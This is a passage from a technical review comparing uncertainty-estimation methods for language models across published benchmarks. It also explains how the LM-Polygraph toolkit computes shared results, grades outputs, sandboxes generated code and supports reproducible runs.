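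The grader and the evaluation measure also affect which method looks best. The embedding-based grades in the study by Huang and colleagues may favour sampling methods, as noted earlier. The study also uses Pearson correlation, which depends on the scores' values as well as their order. Perplexity and the average of −ln *p* rank answers identically, so they always have the same PRR, but their Pearson correlations with quality can differ.

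Counting wins exaggerates the contrast, especially for code. Each combination compares 20 scores, counting both ways of measuring distance between outputs. Four are token-probability scores, four are sampling-based and twelve use token replacement. If all 20 were equally good, the token-probability scores would win about 6 of the 32 text combinations and 3 of the 14 code combinations. They won 1 text combination, which is a real shortfall, and 3 code combinations, which is what chance would produce.

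The individual wins are also weak evidence. The only one on text is average token entropy for GPT-3.5 on ELI5-Category, with a correlation of −0.29 against −0.22 for the best sampling-based score. The comparison uses 100 questions, too few to tell which is better. All three code wins are on HumanEval. Two are by less than 0.005, and the third is the GPT-4o mini result that appears to depend on five failed programs.

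Two studies disagree about how well mean token entropy works for French–English translation. Vashurin and colleagues found that it was the best of all their methods for Mistral when translations were graded with COMET, with a PRR of 0.42. On the same test set, Huang and colleagues found correlations between 0.12 and −0.27, whereas a useful method should have a strongly negative correlation. The studies used different models, prompts, graders and measures, so it is unclear from the published results which of these explains the disagreement.

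### Overall ranks and what they hide

Ou and colleagues ranked 16 methods by their average performance on TriviaQA, GSM8K and HumanEval when models answer without written reasoning. The ranks cover four small models and seven measures. The degree matrix and the sum of eigenvalues came first. Sequence probability came next and was the best of the methods that need only one output. Stated confidence, P(True) and BSDetector followed.

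The two methods that share the lead amount to one result, because they are computed from the same similarity matrix and their AUROCs on these models and datasets differ by at most 0.002. The overall rank also counts some information twice, because two of its seven measures, the area under the accuracy–rejection curve and the area under the risk–coverage curve, add up to almost exactly 1 for each method.

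The degree matrix has a strong overall rank, but its results also differ greatly between models. On TriviaQA, sequence probability did better than the degree matrix with Qwen3-4B (AUROC of 0.85 against 0.76) but much worse with Llama 3.2 3B (0.60 against 0.84).

The calibration results suggest a reason. With Llama 3.2 1B, sequence probability had an expected calibration error and a Brier score of 0.29, and the model answered about 29% of the questions correctly. These three numbers match when nearly all the confidence scores are close to zero. A bare answer of a few tokens rarely has such a low probability, so the Llama models probably kept writing after giving the answer. If so, the sequence probability mostly reflected the extra text rather than the answer, and trimming the outputs might remove much of the apparent difference between models.

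The self-assessment results need a different caution. Ou and colleagues observe that stated confidence, P(True) and BSDetector vary less across datasets than other methods, and infer that self-evaluation gives more robust estimates. But two of these methods seem to have a different set of answers to judge. On GSM8K, Qwen3-4B got about 4% of the problems right in the runs for most methods. If a share *a* of answers is right, even a perfect ordering has an area under the accuracy–rejection curve of only

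*a* × (1 + ln(1/*a*)),

which is 0.17 for *a* = 0.04. P(True) has a reported area of 0.38 and stated confidence 0.31. For P(True), at least 12% of the answers must have been right. A different prompt may have let the model do some of the working, and its better answers would then make these methods look steadier than they are.

### When the model reasons first

GSM8K shows what happens to uncertainty scores when a model can hardly do the task. The table gives the AUROC values Ou and colleagues reported with and without written reasoning. The percentages of correct answers are approximate because they were inferred from the other reported measures.

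| | Qwen3-1.7B, answer only | Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning | Qwen3-4B, answer only | Qwen3-4B, reasoning | Llama 3.2 1B, answer only | Llama 3.2 1B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of right answers | 2% | 70% | 4% | 83% | 3% | 7% |
| Degree matrix | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| BSDetector | 0.35 | 0.93 | 0.37 | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
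| Sequence probability | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Perplexity | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.54 |

Without reasoning, most AUROC scores for the Qwen3 models are near or below chance. The few right answers may be lucky guesses, which nothing in the model's behaviour would distinguish from wrong answers. However, a low share of right answers does not force AUROC towards 0.5. The degree matrix reached 0.62 and 0.67 with the two Llama models, which got between 3% and 7% right.

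Reasoning improved the uncertainty scores most where it also improved the answers. For the Qwen3 models, BSDetector went from worse than guessing to 0.93. Llama 3.2 1B still got more than 90% of problems wrong, and its uncertainty scores changed much less.

Ou and colleagues report that reasoning improved the ranking measures on GSM8K by 33% on average. Part of that gain is automatic, because two of their three ranking measures rise with accuracy. For example, the area under the accuracy–rejection curve is about 0.10 for a perfect ordering when 2% of answers are right, but 0.70 for a random ordering when 70% are right. AUROC, the third measure, does not automatically rise with accuracy, and it shows a real but uneven improvement.

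The degree matrix did well here but poorly on GSM8K in the other benchmark, perhaps because the methods were comparing different kinds of text. With Qwen3-1.7B and reasoning, counting the semantic sets gave an AUROC of 0.87, almost as high as the degree matrix. This is likely if the software compared short final answers, but unlikely if it compared whole solutions, because most solutions would then form their own clusters. In the tests by Vashurin and colleagues, the number of semantic sets had a PRR of only 0.18 and 0.24 on GSM8K.

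Reasoning can also reverse the ranking of methods on a dataset that the model could already handle without it. With Qwen3-4B on TriviaQA, reasoning lowered the AUROC of sequence probability from 0.85 to 0.65 and raised the AUROC of the degree matrix from 0.76 to 0.88. Here too, the calibration error of sequence probability is close to the share of right answers, as it would be if the score covered the whole chain of reasoning and was always near zero. Scoring only the answer tokens might recover some of the lost AUROC, though an answer can look almost certain when it follows reasoning that supports it.

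On HumanEval, the ranking measures fell by an average of 2% with reasoning. Ou and colleagues suggest that answering directly may be preferable for code. But the individual AUROCs have error ranges of four or five percentage points, so the data are also compatible with no effect.

### Prompts

For Llama 2 on French–English translation, Huang and colleagues describe the correlation between uncertainty and quality as moving from −0.19 to −0.75 when they removed the standard system prompt. These are the best results before and after the change, but they come from different methods. Replacing the lowest-entropy token gave −0.19 with the prompt, while VRO went from 0.13 to −0.75 when the prompt was removed.

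The system prompt led Llama 2 to sometimes refuse to translate a sentence because it was "not factually coherent", and to sometimes translate the fixed example in the prompt instead of the new sentence. It also led the model to open many replies by thanking the user for their kind instructions. These behaviours harm sampling-based methods in particular. If a model translates the same example every time, its samples agree perfectly even though the output is useless.

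Removing the system prompt strengthened the best correlation on all four text datasets, by an average of 0.27. On WikiQA it went from −0.37 to −0.59. The methods did not all gain equally, and on translation the correlation for average token entropy stayed at about zero. A researcher who kept the system prompt would have concluded that no method worked well for this model and missed the large advantage that sampling showed without it.

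Reading a sample of outputs before computing any scores would catch most such failures. It takes little time and could prevent a benchmark from attributing the effects of misunderstood instructions to an uncertainty method.

### From small open models to current ones

Most of the evidence in these three studies comes from models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The strongest models tested are GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, both from 2024. The results for the larger models differ enough that simple extrapolation from the smaller ones is unsafe.

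With DeepSeek-V3 on TriviaQA, the degree matrix had an AUROC of only 0.57, below its result for any of the four smaller models in the study by Ou and colleagues. One possible cause is that a stronger model repeats itself more, including when it is wrong. Suppose a score can only distinguish full agreement from any disagreement, and samples disagree on a share *w* of the wrong answers and a share *r* of the right ones. Then

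AUROC = 0.5 + (*w* − *r*)/2.

The AUROC would be 0.57 if samples disagreed on 20% of the wrong answers and 6% of the right ones. The other 80% of wrong answers would look as certain as right ones.

Sampling-based methods still worked for at least one stronger model, GPT-4o mini. On TriviaQA, the best of them had a PRR of 0.60, slightly higher than for the instruction-trained versions of Stable LM (0.58) and Mistral (0.54). DeepSeek-V3's HumanEval result, an AUROC of 0.41 for the degree matrix, is weak evidence either way because the model apparently solved only about a third of the problems, while the far smaller Qwen3-4B solved two thirds. DeepSeek-V3's low solve rate is more likely due to a problem with the format of its programs than to a lack of ability.

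Self-assessment probably improves as models do. Averaged over CoQA, TriviaQA and MMLU, the best sampling-based method outperformed the best form of stated confidence by 0.13 PRR with Stable LM, 0.05 with Mistral and 0.02 with GPT-4o mini. Token probabilities may also become more useful. On ELI5-Category, the correlation between average token entropy and quality was −0.17 to −0.30 for the four OpenAI models, compared with −0.07 to 0.20 for the four open ones. Huang and colleagues suggest that more extensive training gives the OpenAI models better-calibrated probabilities, but the correlations have wide margins of error because the samples contained only 100 questions.

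The findings most likely to hold for current models are those that follow from how the scores are calculated. Ten samples will still carry less information than the exact probability of a multiple-choice letter, and a long chain of reasoning will still push sequence probability towards zero. The ranking of the methods is much less likely to hold. It differs between Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 even on a single dataset, so a ranking from small models is best treated as a list of methods to test on the model and task in question.

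## How a shared toolkit for these comparisons is built

LM-Polygraph, the open-source Python library behind the benchmark by Vashurin and colleagues, runs every uncertainty method on the same outputs. If each method had its own program for prompting the model, drawing samples and grading answers, differences between the programs could look like differences between the methods. Fadeeva, Vashurin and colleagues (2023) introduced the library in *LM-Polygraph*, with a table of 19 methods. The table for version 0.5.0, in LM-Polygraph's *Uncertainty Estimation Toolkit for Transformer Language Models*, has 37. Neither the 2023 paper nor the later benchmark covers code generation.

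LM-Polygraph's *Library design* describes three kinds of component. Model wrappers send prompts to a model and collect its outputs. Stat calculators do the heavy computation, such as drawing samples and comparing them. Estimators, the library's name for uncertainty methods, turn the results into scores.

### Setting up a run

A user starts a benchmark with the command `polygraph_eval` and a configuration file. The file that Fadeeva and colleagues used for CoQA names the dataset, the columns with the questions and reference answers, and the part of the dataset to test on. It limits each answer to 20 tokens. It also sets aside 1,000 training examples for the density-based methods and 1,000 texts from C4, a large collection of web pages, for the methods that compare against general text. LM-Polygraph's *Basic usage* explains that users can override any setting on the command line, so they can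 switch models without editing the file.

The model wrapper limits which methods can run. The wrapper for open models provides token probabilities and internal states. A second wrapper uses vLLM, software that speeds up generation but does not expose internal states, so methods that need them cannot run. A third connects to commercial models, which may return token probabilities or only text. With text alone, LM-Polygraph can run only sampling-based methods and those based on stated confidence.

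For each prompt, the model then generates one greedy output, which the graders assess. It also generates ten samples if any chosen method compares them.

### Computing shared results once

Many methods start from the same few intermediate results:

| Shared result | How the software obtains it | Some methods that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities of the greedy output | One generation | Sequence probability, perplexity, mean token entropy |
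| Probabilities of the same tokens without the prompt | One more pass through the model | Pointwise mutual information |
| Sampled texts | Ten generations | Lexical similarity, semantic entropy, degree matrix |
| Entailment and contradiction between samples | An NLI model | Semantic entropy, degree matrix, eccentricity, sum of eigenvalues |
| Entailment between the output and versions with one token replaced | An NLI model | Claim-conditioned probability |

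Each method lists the results it needs, and a component called the manager works out the order in which to compute them. The procedure is in LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.utils.manager*. Suppose a user selects only the NLI version of the degree matrix, which needs the sampled texts and the matrix of entailment probabilities. Computing those probabilities also requires the sampled texts, so the manager schedules sampling first. If the user adds semantic entropy, the manager reuses both results and adds one step to cluster the samples.

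Generating one greedy output and ten samples for each of 2,000 prompts takes 22,000 generations, of which 20,000 are samples. If ten sampling-based methods each drew their own samples, they would need 200,000. Sampling is usually the slowest part of the run, so sharing the samples saves most of the computing time.

Ten samples form 90 ordered pairs for the NLI model to compare, or 180,000 for the whole dataset. LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.stat_calculators.semantic_matrix* also compares each text with itself, which raises the maximum to 200,000. The number is often much lower because the code first merges identical samples. If ten samples contain three different strings, the NLI model makes 9 comparisons instead of 100, and the code copies the results into the full matrix. Each comparison gives both entailment and contradiction probabilities, so methods based on either can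 use the same results.

### Why sharing makes the comparison fairer

If a model gives an answer a probability of 0.9, ten samples all agree on it about 35% of the time. If two copies of the same method each drew their own ten samples, then on about 45% of such questions one copy's samples would all agree and the other's would not. The copies would get different scores only because their samples differed.

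Shared samples remove this source of difference and allow the paired comparisons described earlier. But an unusual set of samples can still favour one kind of method, so repeating the run with new samples helps show whether the ranking holds.

Sharing settings and models can also put some methods at a disadvantage. Running every method at the same temperature treats them equally, but some may work better at a different one. Errors in a shared NLI model affect every method that uses it, which can make a whole family of methods look weak.

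Methods that seem comparable may use different inputs, even within one library. Kuhn and colleagues attached the question to each answer before comparing meanings. LM-Polygraph builds the matrix for the degree matrix method by comparing the sampled texts without the question. For Semantic Density, it defaults to a different matrix, built from texts joined to the input (*Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.semantic_density*). A gap between these two methods could therefore come partly from how the software presents answers to the NLI model.

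### Grading, scoring and saving

The manager processes the dataset in batches, running the stat calculators, the uncertainty methods and the graders in turn. After the last batch, it applies each scoring measure to every pairing of a method and a grader that work at the same level, so it does not compare a score for one claim with a grade for a whole biography.

According to LM-Polygraph's *UE Manager*, the saved file has four main parts: intermediate results, uncertainty scores, grades and final measures. By default, the intermediate results include only the prompts, references, and greedy texts and tokens. The user has to request the samples and similarity matrices by name. Without them, another researcher can recalculate AUROC or PRR from the file but cannot test a new sampling-based method.

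By default, if a method fails on a single batch, the LM-Polygraph manager continues the run but removes that method from the whole comparison, including the batches it had already completed. According to the setting's description, only the failed batch is skipped. If the computer runs out of memory while building an NLI matrix, every method that needs the matrix can disappear from the results. The saved file does not list the failed methods, so a reader may not know they were tried. The CoQA configuration turns this default off, so the run stops at the first error.

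The other default is that the manager replaces any invalid score from a method with −10,000,000, which ranks the output as one of the most certain. This improves the method's result if the output is good and worsens it if the output is bad. The program prints a warning with the number of invalid scores, but the table of final results leaves it out. Reporting that number beside each method would fix this.

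### Adding a method, dataset or grader

A new method can take only a few lines. The sketch below follows the structure of the library's existing methods and scores a prompt by the share of its samples that are different strings:

```python
import numpy as np
from lm_polygraph.estimators.estimator import Estimator

class DistinctShare(Estimator):
    def __init__(self):
        super().__init__(["sample_texts"], "sequence")

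    def __str__(self):
        return "DistinctShare"

    def __call__(self, stats):
        return np.array([
            len(set(answers)) / len(answers)
            for answers in stats["sample_texts"]
        ])
```

The first method requests the sampled texts and specifies that the score applies to a whole output. The second gives the name used in the results. The third computes the score. The samples "Ulm", "Ulm", "Ulm", "Munich" and "Bavaria" contain three different strings, so the score is 3/5, or 0.6. The class never calls the language model, because the manager supplies the samples.

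The score must rise with uncertainty. Semantic Density measures confidence, so its code returns the negative of the result. Omitting the minus sign would turn an AUROC of 0.80 into 0.20. Comments in the code can be wrong about the direction. In LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.deg_mat*, the opening comment links smaller distances between answers to greater uncertainty, but the formula correctly does the opposite.

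A method that needs a new intermediate result takes more work. The developer has to write a stat calculator, list what it needs and produces, and register it so the manager can find it. LM-Polygraph's *lm_polygraph.stat_calculators package*, an error message in the manager, and the manager's current code each give a different place for this registration. The documentation page for custom modules is still unfinished, so copying a recent component is probably the easiest way to start.

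For each dataset, LM-Polygraph's `lm_polygraph.utils.dataset` module takes a column of inputs, a column of references, a batch size and an optional prompt. Choosing the prompt, length limit and grader is harder. A grader takes the model's outputs and the references and returns one grade per output. Like an uncertainty method, it has a name, a level and a list of the results it requires.

### Settings that can change the results

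Building a toolkit involves many small choices, and published tables rarely list all of them. Vashurin and colleagues describe their prompts and length limits in the paper but refer readers to the code for detailed generation settings.

**Prompts and answer extraction.** Most of the benchmark's prompts follow the formats of lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used framework for testing language models. Base models receive text to continue, while instruction-trained models receive instructions. When a model's output includes both an answer and a confidence level, the software has to separate them. Otherwise, a grader may receive "Paris, 90%" instead of "Paris" and mark the answer wrong.

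LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.stat_calculators.sample* draws ten samples by default, using the temperature in the model's generation settings. For open models, it requires each sample to have at least two tokens and bans line breaks unless the user allows them. A model that answers a multiple-choice question with a one-token letter must therefore add something else. That extra text may differ between samples that chose the same letter, and a word-overlap method would count the difference as disagreement. Neither restriction applies to commercial models, so ten samples from an open model are not quite equivalent to ten from a commercial one.

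The total log-probability that LM-Polygraph stores for a sample includes the token that ends the text, but the list of individual token values stored beside it does not. For instance, if "Ulm" is one token with a probability of 0.8 and the model then stops with a probability of 0.5, the total corresponds to a probability of 0.4 and the list to 0.8. The difference matters most for short answers, where one token is a large part of the total.

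The same NLI model can produce different clusters under different clustering rules. To compute the number of semantic sets, the 2023 paper puts two answers in one cluster if entailment is more likely than contradiction in both directions. Suppose an NLI model gives a pair 0.3 for entailment, 0.6 for neither and 0.1 for contradiction in both directions. This rule merges the answers, while a rule that requires entailment to be the most likely label keeps them apart.

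Fadeeva and colleagues limited outputs to 3 tokens for bAbI, a set of simple reasoning questions, 20 for CoQA, 56 for XSum and 107 for translation. These limits are long enough for 99% of the training references, but longer outputs may be cut off. When the manager is called from Python, the default limit is 100 tokens. The average GSM8K reference solution has 129, so many solutions would be cut off before the final number and marked wrong.

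**Multiple references.** Some datasets, such as TriviaQA, have several accepted answers to a question. For these, LM-Polygraph has an option that grades an output against each reference and keeps the highest grade, as its *Advanced Usage* explains. An answer that scores 0.1 against one reference and 0.9 against another gets 0.9. Anyone who adds such a dataset has to turn the option on themselves.

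For question answering, Vashurin and colleagues use AlignScore to test whether the model's output supports the reference, not the reverse. An output stating that Jane Austen published *Pride and Prejudice* in 1813 supports the reference "1813", but "1813" does not support the whole output. This direction avoids penalising correct explanations, but it can miss false ones, because an answer with the right year and the wrong author still supports the reference.

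### Running generated programs safely

A toolkit that grades code by functional correctness has to run programs that nobody has checked, so it needs a sandbox. This is an isolated environment that blocks a program from reaching the network or the user's files, and stops it if it uses too much time or memory. Without a sandbox, a faulty program could delete data or prevent the benchmark from finishing.

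The sandbox's limits affect the grades. A correct program that needs eight seconds will pass under a ten-second limit and fail under a five-second one. A busy computer can also slow a program enough to exceed the limit. The version of Python or of a library can also affect whether a program works, especially on datasets such as BigCodeBench that use many libraries.

Uncertainty methods can also share the outputs of running code. With 164 HumanEval problems, 11 programs per problem and 20 inputs per program, the software would run programs 36,080 times. It could store the outputs once for use by every method that groups programs by behaviour. These inputs must be separate from the official tests that decide the grade.

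Someone adding such a grader to LM-Polygraph would also need to handle its errors, because the manager catches errors in stat calculators and uncertainty methods but not in graders. One unhandled crash would stop the benchmark. The grader should catch crashes in generated programs and give those programs a grade of 0. If the sandbox itself fails, the grader can return an invalid number so that LM-Polygraph leaves that output out of the scoring instead of counting the fault as the model's mistake.

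### What others need to reproduce a result

Publishing the code is not enough, because the same code can run with many settings. The materials below allow different kinds of checks:

| Published material | What others can do with it |
|---|---|
| Model version, prompts, example order, random seeds, generation settings, software versions and full configuration | Repeat the run |
| Each greedy output with its grade and uncertainty scores | Recalculate the measures, change thresholds and estimate margins of error |
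| Sampled texts with their token probabilities | Test new sampling-based methods |
| The grader's version, settings and, for a judge, its prompt and replies | Check or replace the grades |
| Tests, time and memory limits, and library versions for code | Run the programs again |

Saving individual outputs is especially important for commercial models, which may change, be withdrawn or respond differently to the same prompt. The saved outputs may then be the only exact record of the experiment.

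Storing a model's full token distributions takes far more space than storing its text. Suppose 2,000 outputs average 30 tokens, and the model has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. Storing every probability as a four-byte number would take about 31 gigabytes. Storing only the probability of each chosen token would take 240 kilobytes, and adding the entropy at each position would double that. These two numbers per token are enough to compute sequence probability, perplexity and mean token entropy, but not for methods that examine the alternative tokens.

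The manager saves its results in a Python format that can contain executable code, and the library's loading function turns off the check that would block that code. Researchers who share results should therefore include a plain text version, so that others can read them without having to trust the file.

Software versions matter because the documentation can fall behind the code. An example on LM-Polygraph's package page shows a mean token entropy of about −6.504 for a small Qwen model, but entropy cannot be negative. The same number, to 15 decimal places, appears in LM-Polygraph's usage guide as the result for pointwise mutual information with a different model, so someone probably changed the example code without running it again. The installed package also leaves out the default benchmark configurations, which are in the project's repository, so researchers should publish the configuration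 they used.

### Toolkits for other users

TruthTorchLM, a library from 2025, offers more than 30 methods for predicting whether an output is true. Besides uncertainty scores, it includes methods that check an output against documents or search results. It works with open and commercial models and can split long texts into claims and calibrate scores on graded examples. It suits users who care more about catching false statements than about comparing only uncertainty methods.

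UQLM, a Python package from the US healthcare company CVS Health, is aimed more at developers who want to score responses in an application. It gives each response a confidence score between 0 and 1, based on agreement between sampled responses, token probabilities or another model's evaluation. Developers still need graded examples from their application to check whether these scores are calibrated.

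LM-Polygraph can also score individual responses, but its manager is designed mainly for running many methods on a whole dataset. Fadeeva and colleagues built a web demo for ordinary users that showed a confidence score beside each chat reply, but the project no longer supports it.

### When an output is one step of a longer task

LM-Polygraph stores scores for whole outputs, tokens and claims, but an AI agent produces a chain of outputs. It may search for a file, read it, edit it and run a program, with each step depending on the results of earlier ones. A score for each step does not directly give the chance that the whole task will succeed.

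A task with 20 steps, each with a 98% chance of being right, succeeds only about 67% of the time if mistakes are independent and any mistake ruins the result. Real steps are not independent, and agents sometimes notice and correct their mistakes, so multiplying the step probabilities can overestimate or underestimate the success rate.

An early mistake can also make later uncertainty scores misleading. If an agent opens the wrong customer's file at step 2, ten samples of its next message may all agree because they start from the same wrong file. To detect the mistake by sampling, the software would have to restart the task from before step 2. That requires a copy of the files and systems the agent is using, and ten full attempts take far more computation than ten short answers.

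Selective prediction is also harder for agents. A question-answering system can withhold an uncertain answer without changing anything else, but an agent that stops partway through a task may already have sent an email or changed half of a database. A score is therefore useful only if it alerts the user before the agent takes an action that cannot be undone.
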